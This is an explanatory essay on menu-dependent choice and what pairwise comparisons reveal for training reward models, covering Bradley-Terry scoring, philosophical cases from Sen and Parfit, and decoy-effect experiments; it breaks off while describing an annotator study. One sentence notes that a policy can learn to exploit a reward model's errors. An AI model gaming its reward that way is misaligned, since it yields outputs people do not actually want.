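# Inferring preferences from pairwise comparisons when choice depends on the menu

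## What is a menu-dependent choice, and how are reward models trained on comparisons?

A choice is menu-dependent when adding or removing a third option changes which of two options someone picks. In the usual example, a diner choosing between salmon and steak orders the salmon. The waiter then says the kitchen also has frog legs today, and the diner, who never wanted frog legs, switches to the steak.

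Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published a version of this story in a 1957 textbook on game theory. In their version, as retold in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009), the diner has a sensible reason for his choices. He knows from experience that only good restaurants serve frog legs, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, use the salmon version to show that no set of fixed scores can account for both orders. If each dish had one fixed score and the diner ordered the dish with the highest, his first order would require salmon to score above steak, and his second would require the opposite.

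Developers of AI systems rely on fixed scores of this kind. They train a model, called a reward model, on human or machine judgments to score a system's outputs, then use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. The judgments nearly always have the form "A is better than B". Whether that is a problem depends on how people's choices change with the options available.

### Menus and consistency

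A menu is the set of options available in a given choice. A choice function is a rule that states, for every menu, which option the person takes from it. The diner's two orders are two entries in his choice function:

C({salmon, steak}) = salmon

C({salmon, steak, frog legs}) = steak

Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow the rule to return several options to cover ties, but the diner needs only one. A choice function specifies which options are picked but not why.

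These two entries violate contraction consistency, the condition that an option a person chooses from a menu is one he would also choose from any smaller menu containing it. (Economists also call it Chernoff's condition or, following Amartya Sen, property alpha.) The diner chooses steak from the three-dish menu but switches to salmon when the frog legs are removed, even though steak is still available. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count this among the weakest consistency conditions in the literature, so violating it is a fairly serious departure from the textbook account of choice.

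Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, cite a result of Sen's that a single preference relation between pairs of options can account for all of a person's choices exactly when those choices satisfy contraction consistency and an expansion condition, which requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen when the menus are combined. So no list of pairwise preferences, however complete, can determine what someone like the diner chooses from every menu.

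People's choices are also noisy. The same diner might order salmon on most evenings and steak on others, so we can compare how often he picks each dish from different menus. In 1959, Luce proposed a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to be the same in every menu that contains both. If the diner orders salmon three times as often as steak from a two-dish menu, he must also order it three times as often as steak from a ten-dish menu. He may order both less often because he now sometimes has the duck, but the ratio must stay the same. IIA can fail even if salmon remains his favourite, for example if the odds of salmon over steak fall from 3:1 to 2:1 when the frog legs are added.

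The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a different condition, which concerns combining many people's rankings into one group ranking. It requires that the group's order of two options depend only on how each member ranks those two against each other. For example, suppose five friends must agree on one dish, and each gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank salmon first, then steak, then frog legs. The other two rank steak first, then frog legs, then salmon. Steak beats salmon by 7 points to 6. If those two then move frog legs to last place, salmon rises to 8 points and beats steak, which stays at 7. The group's order of salmon and steak has flipped, although nobody has changed how they rank one against the other. This violates Arrow's condition even though the menu stayed the same.

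*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), a paper on group decisions, separates the two ideas into one axiom about people's preferences over options outside the menu and another about removing options from the menu. It argues that both axioms force a social planner to ignore useful context. From here on, IIA means Luce's condition, which is about one chooser and a changing menu.

### From a comparison to a score

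Reward models come mostly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It is used for questions with no answer key, such as which of two explanations is clearer.

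To collect comparison data, a language model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person, or another language model following written instructions, marks the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better it is. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". But according to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on pairs, with each judgment reduced to one chosen and one rejected response. He calls the pairwise format a convention and lists alternatives that developers seldom use at scale, such as a single thumbs-up or a written critique.

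Sometimes the annotator sees a larger menu. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. A ranking made with nine responses in view therefore enters the loss as a set of pairwise comparisons.

The next step turns the pairs into scores, and the standard tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between one fixed score for A and one for B:

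P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of A. If A scores higher than B by ln 3, which is about 1.10, then exp(−ln 3) is 1/3, and the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of twice ln 3 gives 90%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. A response's score can depend on the prompt but not on the response it is compared with, so a mediocre poem about a goldfish has the same score whether the other poem is brilliant or terrible.

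The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, training computes a loss, −ln P(chosen over rejected), and adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss is about 0.29 if the model scores the chosen response ln 3 above the rejected one, and about 1.39 if it scores it ln 3 below. Repeating this over the whole dataset brings the scores to the values that best reproduce the recorded choices.

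Once developers have trained the reward model, they no longer use the comparisons. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. A simpler use of the reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which developers generate N responses, score them all and keep the top one. They are then using a score fitted to pairs to choose from a menu of N.

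*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes as a strong assumption the idea that a single reward determines human preference, and Pukdee and colleagues note that real comparison data may not fit the model. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. These views are compatible, since an approximation may work well on average and still fail systematically for one kind of preference.

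### What happens on larger menus

The Bradley-Terry formula covers pairs and nothing else. To get predictions for a menu of three or more, one needs an extension, and the usual one is the logit rule:

P(A from menu M) = exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r(X)) over every option X in M)

With two options on the menu, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels their shared denominator and leaves exp(r(A) − r(B)). No other option appears in that expression, so the odds of A over B are the same on every menu that contains both, which is IIA.

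The diner's dishes show how rigid this is. Salmon has a score of ln 3 and steak has a score of 0. We then add frog legs to the menu, first with a modest score and then with a high one.

| Menu | Salmon | Steak | Frog legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and steak | 75% | 25% | not offered |
| Frog legs added, with score 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Frog legs added, with score ln 6 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

In every row, customers are three times as likely to choose salmon as steak. Adding frog legs to the menu can only reduce both dishes' shares by the same proportion, so no score for frog legs can put steak ahead of salmon.

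Developers who ask annotators to rank longer lists still assume IIA if they then fit the standard model for rankings, Plackett-Luce. This model treats a ranking as a series of logit choices, in which the annotator picks the top item from the full list, then the next from what is left, and so on. Each choice follows the logit rule and therefore satisfies IIA. Some developers have used Plackett-Luce for reward models, and Lambert notes that with two options it reduces to Bradley-Terry.

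If someone asked the diner every evening to choose between only salmon and steak, a Bradley-Terry model would fit his answers well. The error comes from assuming that the same two scores can be used to predict his choice, or to choose for him, when the menu also has frog legs.

### Menu effects and menu-dependent values

So far "menu-dependent" has described behaviour. A menu effect is an observed change in the choice between two options when other options are added or removed, whatever its cause. A menu-dependent value is a value that an option has partly because of the other options that were available and not chosen. A guest who would take an apple from a full bowl, but leaves the last one for somebody else, has a menu-dependent value, because taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of six. The diner does not have a menu-dependent value, because he wants a well-cooked dinner whichever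 card he reads. The longer card only changes his estimate of which dish will be well cooked.

A second diner places the same two orders, but he orders steak only because talk of frog legs flusters him, and he regrets it when the plate arrives. His choice function is identical to the first diner's, yet a friend ordering for them both from the three-dish menu ought to get steak for the first and salmon for the second. The friend cannot tell which diner is which from a record of their orders, however long.

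Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues more generally that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree. They examine four cases that violate contraction consistency, including the restaurant, and find none of the choosers irrational once the reasons are known.

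If a person's values depend on the menu, an agent that acts for him should respect that. But if an extra option merely confused him, following his choice may serve him badly. So it would be wrong for a reward model to treat all menu effects as noise, or to preserve them all.

Two questions follow. The first is what comparisons, especially pairwise ones, can reveal about someone whose choices depend on the menu. The second is when a principal is justified in accepting an agent's selection. The principal is the person on whose behalf the choice is made, and the agent is the human or AI system that makes it. The principal often sees only what the agent picked, or sees the menu but understands it less well than the agent does.

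## Why would a reasonable person value an option by what else was on offer?

The guest who leaves the last apple for somebody else comes from Sen's 1993 paper. She can take the one apple left in the basket (y) or take nothing (x), and she takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken y:

C({x, y}) = x

C({x, y, z}) = y

Her choices violate contraction consistency in the same way as the diner's, but only because she minds leaving the others without an apple.

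### Manners and fairness

Manners can make someone's pairwise choices the reverse of their preferences. Sen also imagines someone who likes cake and wants as big a slice as she can have without looking greedy, so she never takes the largest. She takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, and the smaller slice when offered any two. Anyone who had only watched her choose between pairs would conclude that she likes small slices best and, if serving her from a tray of ten, would give her the smallest, when she would have taken the second largest.

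The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura model such a person by treating manners as a list of prohibitions. They delete from each menu whatever the norm forbids, then ask whether the person chooses consistently from what remains, as the apple guest does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this makes manners absolute. Someone who adores mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango from the tray, knowing that it is rude, though he would leave the last pear. He weighs the rudeness of taking a fruit against how much he wants it, and taking it is rude only with some menus.

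Fairness can depend on the menu too. Luce and Raiffa described an arbitrator who looks at how far each party falls short of the most they could have got. In a simple version with money, Ann and Ben ask him to split £10, and he tries to equalise their shortfalls. If every split is possible, he awards £5 each, leaving each £5 short. Now suppose Ann cannot receive more than £5. An equal split is still available, but it would give Ann her maximum and leave Ben £5 short. So the arbitrator gives Ann £2.50 and Ben £7.50, and each is £2.50 short. Not everyone will think this fair to Ann, who loses half her money because the menu no longer includes splits that he would not have chosen anyway. But the arbitrator is following a principle, and he needs to know the whole menu to apply it.

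### What a menu reveals, and what a refusal means

In another of Sen's cases, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than not. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. As with the frog legs, an extra option she never wanted reverses her choice between the other two.

The other option matters because she learns something about her host from it. The diner learns about the restaurant in the same way, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest treating the steak as a gamble whose odds depend on the menu. Suppose that, whatever the menu, a good steak is worth 10 to the diner, a bad one 0 and the salmon 6. If he thinks the steak has an even chance of being good, it is worth 5 to him and he orders the salmon. If seeing frog legs on the menu raises that chance to 80%, the steak is worth 8 and he orders it instead.

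Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate these cases from the apple by asking whether we can state what the person cares about without mentioning the menu. We can for the tea guest, who doesn't want to spend an afternoon with a cocaine user, and for the diner, who wants a well-cooked steak, but not for the guest who won't take the last fruit of its kind. So the tea guest shows a menu effect but has no menu-dependent value. If a friend had already told her about the host's habits, the offer of cocaine would have made no difference to her choice, whereas no news about the apple would make the other guest willing to take the last one.

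Sen's example of fasting passes the same test as the apple. A fasting man and a starving man eat equally little, but only the fasting man could have eaten. If guards bring a prisoner on hunger strike a full dinner and a crust of bread, he refuses both, and everyone understands why. If they have only the crust, refusing it would hardly count as a protest, and he may as well eat it. The prisoner learns nothing about the food from the presence of the dinner, but the dinner matters because refusing it makes his hunger a protest.

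People can also refuse every available option in protest at how the menu came about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss work by Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu on this behavior. For example, a reader might buy the government's newspaper from a full newsstand but refuse it once the government has closed all the other newspapers.

### When the alternatives make an act wrong

Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, gives two versions of a moral case. In the first, you can do nothing, or you can save a stranger from losing an arm by making a great sacrifice, though one smaller than the stranger's loss. Saving the arm would be admirable but not required. In the second, you could also save both of the stranger's arms by making the same sacrifice. Parfit thinks that you may still do nothing, but that it would now be wrong to save only one arm, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice.

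Such cases need not involve a sacrifice by the person choosing. Parfit also describes a woman who can have either no child or a child with a mild disability, and both choices are permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, he thinks it would be wrong to have the child with it, although she could still permissibly have no child.

Joe Horton built a puzzle on this structure in a 2017 paper, *The All or Nothing Problem*. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms. Most people's verdicts on the possible menus would be these:

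| Menu | What is permissible |
|---|---|
| Save none, save one | Either |
| Save none, save both | Either |
| Save one, save both | Save both |
| Save none, save one, save both | Save none or save both |

These verdicts are less disruptive than the apple guest's choices. They satisfy contraction consistency, because saving none is permissible on the full menu and remains so on the smaller ones. We can also work out the last row from the pairs, if an act is permissible whenever no alternative makes it wrong. But fixed scores cannot reproduce the verdicts, because saving none would have to score the same as saving one and the same as saving both, while saving both scored higher than saving one.

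In Horton's puzzle, a man dislikes one of the two children and is willing to save only the other. If saving neither is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems to follow that he ought to save neither. Horton finds this unacceptable, since a good moral view shouldn't discourage anyone from saving a child. He argues that because the man is willing to give up his arms for one child, he has no excuse for not saving both. The man ought to save both, and if he won't, he ought to save one.

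Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sees two difficulties with Horton's view. First, nobody who made a sacrifice for others would ever have gone beyond their duty, because they must have been willing to make it, and on Horton's view that willingness made it a duty. Second, if two people both keep their arms, the one who was willing to lose them has acted wrongly and the one who was never willing has not, so selfish people would have less demanding duties than generous ones.

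Pummer rejects the step from "saving none is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save none". In his more extreme case, you can do nothing, die horribly to save a hundred children, or die just as horribly to save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Saving only the hundred is wrong, since you would be letting a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't save the foot that he must let the hundred die as well. Pummer concludes that an act can be wrong and yet permissible given that you won't do the best thing.

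It is less clear that the value of the act changes. Parfit assumes acting wrongly is worse than acting permissibly. On that assumption, saving one arm is better than doing nothing when those are the only options, but worse when you could have saved both. Act consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, rank saving one arm above doing nothing on both menus. Pummer doesn't rely on consequentialism, but he also thinks saving the hundred is morally better than saving nobody, even when it is wrong. That seems right, because the hundred children would be alive whether or not you could also have saved a foot. If so, the menu affects whether you have an adequate excuse, but not how much good you did.

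### Regret

People also care about what they missed. In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, published theories of choice under uncertainty in which people anticipate regret. If you choose an option that pays a and the option you rejected would have paid b, Loomes and Sugden take the value of the result to be

a + R(a − b)

where R is negative if you did worse than you could have done, and may be positive if you did better. The value of a payoff therefore depends on what else you could have chosen.

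This can produce a cycle. There are three equally likely states of the world, and three options with these payoffs:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each option pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so someone who cared only about payoffs and their probabilities would be indifferent between them. Suppose instead that someone doesn't mind missing out by 1 but feels one unit of regret when she misses out by 2. When she compares two options, she gives a payoff gap of 1 a weight of 1 and a gap of 2 a weight of 3, because she gains 2 units and avoids the unit of regret.

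Between A and B, B is ahead by 1 in states 1 and 2, and A is ahead by 2 in state 3. A lead of 2 counts as 3, so A wins by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Between B and C, C is ahead by 1 in states 1 and 3, and B by 2 in state 2, so B wins by 1. Between C and A, A is ahead by 1 in states 2 and 3, and C by 2 in state 1, so C wins by 1. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

No fixed scores can fit these choices, even if she only ever sees two options at a time. A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

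The usual objection to cyclical preferences is that they let other people take your money. Holding B, she would pay a penny to swap it for A, then another to swap A for C, then another to swap C for B, and she would be back where she started with three pennies fewer. But she would only do this if she treated each swap as a choice between two options. If she knows that all three are available, and she measures her regret against the best payoff she missed, then each option has exactly one state in which she misses out by 2. All three come out level and no swap is worth a penny. (This is itself a violation of contraction consistency, since A is among her choices from the full menu but loses to C when they are the only two.)

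Regret is unpleasant, so a person who is prone to it has a reason to avoid it, even if she should perhaps train herself out of it.

### Does the dependence vanish when we describe the options fully?

Many decision theorists would reply that none of these people's values depend on the menu, and that we left relevant details out when we described their options. On one evening the guest could take the last apple, and on the other she could take one of two. Taking the last apple is rude, and she doesn't want to be rude. If we include this detail, taking an apple is a different option on each evening, so she cannot have violated contraction consistency.

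In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguishes culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is only what the person ends up with, such as an apple. A comprehensive outcome also includes how she came to have it, including what else she could have taken and, in some cases, whether she was the one who chose. Recording comprehensive outcomes makes sense of the guest's choices, which look inconsistent if we record only culmination outcomes.

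Fuller descriptions can also account for regret. "A, having rejected B" is a different outcome from "A, having rejected C", so the three comparisons involve six outcomes and there is no cycle. Each outcome can even have a fixed score, found by adding up the payoffs over the three states and subtracting the regret. "A, having rejected B" then scores 3 and "B, having rejected A" scores 2, and the other two pairs work the same way.

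But anyone can redescribe their options this way. The second diner, who orders steak because talk of frog legs flusters him, can also claim that "steak after hearing about frog legs" is a different dish. Bhattacharyya and colleagues examine the effect of attaching the whole menu to the description of every option. No menu is then contained in any other, and it becomes logically impossible to violate contraction consistency or any of the stronger conditions they consider. Even someone who picked dishes by rolling a die would satisfy these conditions, so satisfying them reveals nothing about how a person chooses.

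So the reply needs a rule for when two descriptions name different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to prefer taking one of two apples to taking the last one, so these can count as different outcomes. Hearing about frog legs is no reason to want a steak more, unless it tells you something about the steak. The flustered diner's two steaks are therefore the same outcome, and his choices are inconsistent.

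Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses this to argue against the popular moderate Humean view that reason requires our preferences to be consistent with each other but doesn't otherwise restrict what we prefer. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when he could go mountaineering, so it is a different outcome from staying at home when he could visit Rome. If he can always draw such distinctions, the consistency requirement rules nothing out. Disallowing some of them would take a principle about which differences are worth caring about, and reason would then restrict what he prefers in ways that go beyond consistency.

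Philip Pettit and James Dreier have defended positions closer to Hume's, on which the person's own concerns settle whether two outcomes differ. Pettit argues that people want options for the properties they think the options have, so two outcomes differ for someone if they differ in a property she cares about. Consistency still constrains her choices. If the guest cares about not leaving others without, she should also hesitate to take the last biscuit or the last chair, and we can check whether she does. But if the flustered diner really does care whether anyone has mentioned frog legs, Pettit's approach would treat outcomes that differ in that respect as different, while Broome's would not.

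*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) offers another defense of moderate Humeans. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision already captures everything relevant to the person, so the theory can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. On this view, Broome has shown that we need a separate theory of how to describe decisions, and moderate Humeans can accept that.

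Even with a good rule, there are some comparisons that choices can't directly reveal. For example, we may want to know whether taking the last apple is a little worse for the guest than taking one of two, or much worse. We can't offer her both, because an apple can't be the last one and one of two at the same time. If we asked her to choose between a basket with one apple and a basket with two, she would see three apples, and taking the only apple from one basket while two more sit beside it isn't the act we wanted to know about. The same difficulty arises in comparing Maurice's two ways of staying at home. In general, "x chosen from S" and "x chosen from T" never appear on the same menu, so no choice directly reveals how they compare. We could ask the guest how much ruder taking the last apple feels, but then we would be relying on what she tells us rather than on her choices.

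As a compromise, Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose sorting the menus that contain an option into groups and treating the option as the same within each group. If the guest only cares whether a pear is the last of its kind, then the last pear in a tray of five and the last pear in a tray of fifty are the same option, and she should treat them consistently. Putting all menus in one group gives the original theory, and giving each menu its own group again makes any set of choices count as consistent. Under any grouping in between, her choices can fail a consistency test. But they take the grouping as given. Somebody has to know what the guest cares about before her choices can show whether she is consistent, which supports Sen's original point. Redescribing the options is a good way to defend the guest's choices, but it is much less useful to a stranger trying to infer her values from them.

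### When comparison itself distorts judgment

Except for the flustered diner, the people in these cases so far have had good reasons for their choices. Jian (2025) argues in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* that comparing even two options can mislead a person about both, because either one can distort how the other looks. Most research on menu effects instead examines how a third option, such as a decoy, sways a choice between two others.

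His main example is Chad, who must choose between his marriage and a new relationship. When Chad considers each by itself, he cherishes the marriage, and the new relationship doesn't appeal to him much. But next to his mundane marriage, the new relationship looks endearingly quirky, so he prefers it whenever he compares the two. He leaves his wife. Without the marriage as a contrast, the new relationship no longer looks quirky, and he stops liking it.

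Jian explains this with contrast effects, in which a reference point pushes a person's judgment of something else away from it. Suppose a snobbish buyer wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. She thinks a certain Jaguar is expensive enough when she sees it beside a very cheap Kia, but not when she sees it alone. She might like the Kia on its own, because it is roomy and cheap to run, and still choose the Jaguar whenever she sees both. Psychologists have found contrast effects on judgments of car prices in experiments, which supports the mechanism. Jian claims only that the effect can be large enough to reverse a choice, and the experiments don't show how often it is.

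Redescribing the options doesn't help Chad, because he wants a relationship that is quirky, not one that only looks quirky next to something else. The comparison misleads him about whether he has found it. The tea guest's concerns aren't about the menu either, but she learned something true from the menu she was offered.

A consistency check would not catch the mistake either. Jian adds a third option, in which Chad leaves both women, and Chad likes this option least however he considers it. His pairwise preferences are then complete and transitive, with the new relationship first, the marriage second and solitude last, so they fit a set of fixed scores. But if he considered each option alone, he would rank the marriage first.

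Jian considers two defenses of the standard view that rational choice rests on comparisons. The first counts only the comparisons a person would make if nothing distorted his judgment. But rationality is supposed to concern what makes sense from the person's own point of view, and leaving made sense to Chad at the time. The second defense accepts this and says that Chad chose rationally, and can still feel good about his choice by remembering what he left. Jian answers that Chad's evaluation still rests on a distorted judgment, and that rational people are usually supposed to assess where they are now without looking back at what they gave up. If Chad could easily undo the choice, he might well do so. Jian doesn't think either defense settles the matter, though he is more hopeful about the first.

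His objection to that reply seems weaker when somebody else is choosing for Chad. A friend deciding for him can ask which relationship he would be glad to have a year later, when he is no longer comparing it with the other one. She doesn't need to ask which choice would have been rational for him given his confusion.

Jian accepts that a competing option can also help someone see merits that were hidden, and that judgments made in isolation have errors of their own. So people shouldn't always judge options one at a time. Someone who tastes a slightly rancid olive oil may not notice anything wrong until he tries a fresh one beside it. If he liked the first oil on its own but rejects it after tasting both, the second judgment is the one to trust.

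## How far do irrelevant options sway people's choices, and AI models' choices?

To test how people respond to an extra option, researchers in psychology and marketing usually offer one group two products and another group the same two plus a third. They have run these experiments for about fifty years and found three patterns, though the best known has been hard to reproduce with realistic products.

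### What a third option can do

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky described the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more customers from the options it resembles than from the others. Suppose 75% of a restaurant's customers order salmon and 25% order steak. The kitchen adds trout, which appeals mostly to people who like fish, and the shares become 40% salmon, 35% trout and 25% steak. The odds of salmon over steak have fallen from 3:1 to 1.6:1, which violates IIA. But the customers who switched may like trout better than either, without having changed their minds about salmon and steak. So when the data pool many people, the similarity effect is a problem for the logit rule but isn't evidence that the menu swayed anyone.

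Adding trout to the menu also didn't make steak more popular. Most models of choice, including many that drop IIA, require that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Economists call this condition regularity, and as late as 1977 Luce wrote that no experiment had refuted it.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to refute it. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for a camera and television sets, describing each option by two numbers. The beers looked like this:

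| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap beer | $1.80 | 50 |
| Better beer | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy for the cheap beer | $1.80 | 40 |
| Decoy for the better beer | $3.00 | 70 |

Nobody has a reason to buy the $1.80 decoy, because the cheap beer costs the same and tastes better. The better beer is less clearly preferable to the decoy, because it costs more. Huber and colleagues predicted that adding this decoy would push students towards the cheap beer, and that adding the $3.00 decoy instead would push them towards the better one. In this attraction effect, people choose an option more often when the menu also contains something similar but plainly worse.

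On average, a decoy raised the share of people choosing the option it was meant to help (the target) by 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share went from 44% to 66%. Hardly anyone chose the decoys.

The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers. In 69 cases a student chose the target only when the decoy was there, but in 40 cases a student chose it only when the decoy was absent, which the decoy effect can't explain. If those 40 cases are noise, and noise is equally common in both directions, the decoys account for only about 29 of some 550 choices.

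It is still unclear why decoys work. One idea is that a 20-point gap in quality looks smaller when the beers on offer range from 40 to 70 than when they range from 50 to 70. If so, a decoy with a quality of 30 should have worked better than one with 40, but decoys that stretched the range further did no better on average. Another idea is that people compare the options in pairs and count wins, which helps the target because it always beats the decoy. Neither idea gives the student a good reason to switch, because the decoy provides no information about how the other two beers taste. The diner, by contrast, could learn something about the kitchen from seeing frog legs on the menu.

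The third pattern is the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989. Suppose the shop adds a beer of quality 90 for $3.40, making the $2.60 beer the middle option. The new beer isn't a decoy in the earlier sense, because it is the best on offer. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes how buyers who would otherwise have taken the cheapest beer can then switch to the middle one. This is harder to call a mistake, because someone who doesn't know how much she cares about quality might sensibly avoid both extremes. In *Learning What to Want* (2015), Srivastava and Schrater go further and derive the main context effects from a model in which people learn from past choices what is acceptable.

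### Does the attraction effect survive realistic products?

Shoppers rarely see quality as a number. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or read a description of at least one product feature instead of getting a number for it. Their decoys included a bruised apple, diluted Kool-Aid, a hotel room with slightly worse decor at the same price, and *Grease 2*. Each study had between 68 and 681 participants, and none found an attraction effect.

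The target's share rose in only three of the 19 studies, by at most 5 points, and fell in 14. Some of those falls happened just because a few people picked the decoy. But adding a bottle called Duck Fart Spring Water reduced the share choosing the ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%, although only 2% chose Duck Fart. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect.

They then changed only how they displayed the options. In one study, 507 people could choose a 73% chance of winning $197 or a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, which is worse than the 28% gamble in both chance and prize. Some participants read the chances as percentages and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. A second study, with 791 people, used smaller prizes.

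| Study | Display of the chances | Chose risky gamble, no decoy | Chose risky gamble, decoy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| First | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Second | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy made a large difference to people who read percentages and almost none to people who saw wheels. Even without a decoy, replacing the percentages with a wheel raised the risky gamble's share by 10 points in the first study and 13 in the second, nearly as much as the decoy did.

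Frederick and colleagues argue that numbers invite the kind of comparison that produces the decoy effect. In a third study, they asked half of 511 people to estimate the percentages from the wheel before choosing. The estimates were accurate on average, but the decoy still had no effect, which fits their argument less well.

They also tried to repeat five earlier studies that had reported the effect with realistic products, but could not reproduce any of them. Yang and Lynn reported similar trouble in the same year. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on conditions such as people having no strong prior preference between the two main options and noticing that the decoy is worse. The point about prior preferences is reasonable for the Kool-Aid, since somebody who hates grape won't choose it just because a worse grape drink is next to it.

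Yet in 2021 Trendl and colleagues tested films under all of these conditions and, according to Rath and colleagues, found an effect of precisely zero. Rath and colleagues suspect that some of the failed tests did not meet a further condition, that the decoy must be truly worse than the target but not truly worse than its rival. They may be right, but each added condition makes it less likely that an ordinary shop, or an ordinary pair of AI answers, will meet them all.

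Recent papers still report that irrelevant options sway people's choices. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, point to context effects in both field and laboratory data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked 501 people to choose printers, televisions and phone plans from short descriptions of price and quality. They found a modest attraction effect. The decoy multiplied the odds of choosing the target by an estimated factor of roughly 1.4, which would raise a 50% share to about 59%. They found no compromise effect overall, though it did appear among people who took longer to answer.

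A small result from Frederick and colleagues may be the most relevant one for reward models. An earlier experiment that described product quality both in words and with a number had found an attraction effect. They reproduced the effect with the original materials, but it disappeared when they removed the number and kept the words. AI answers usually come without scores, so a bad answer may do little to make a similar but better one more appealing. An agent choosing from a table of flights or laptops is in a setting much closer to the beer experiment.

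### Side by side, or one at a time

People can also judge an option on its own. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered about $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, about $24 compared with about $20 for the larger one.

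Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easier to judge. This isn't a menu effect, since it concerns whether people compare options at all.

This matters for reward models because annotators usually compare two answers side by side, while a user normally reads one. As with the two olive oils, the comparison can expose a real flaw, such as a missing warning in an answer about a medicine. But it can also make a clear, short answer look worse than it would to a user who saw it alone.

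*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores for individual text responses with separate judgments of which response in a pair was better. The two methods gave different results about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Scores often tie, so this figure probably overstates how often annotators reversed a clear preference. Human annotators favored dense responses more when scoring them individually and accurate responses more when comparing pairs.

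That evidence gives developers who want accurate answers some reason to prefer comparisons. But they shouldn't expect scores learned from comparisons to predict how users will rate an answer they read on its own.

### Annotators who don't notice a swap

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators remember which answer they preferred. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected.

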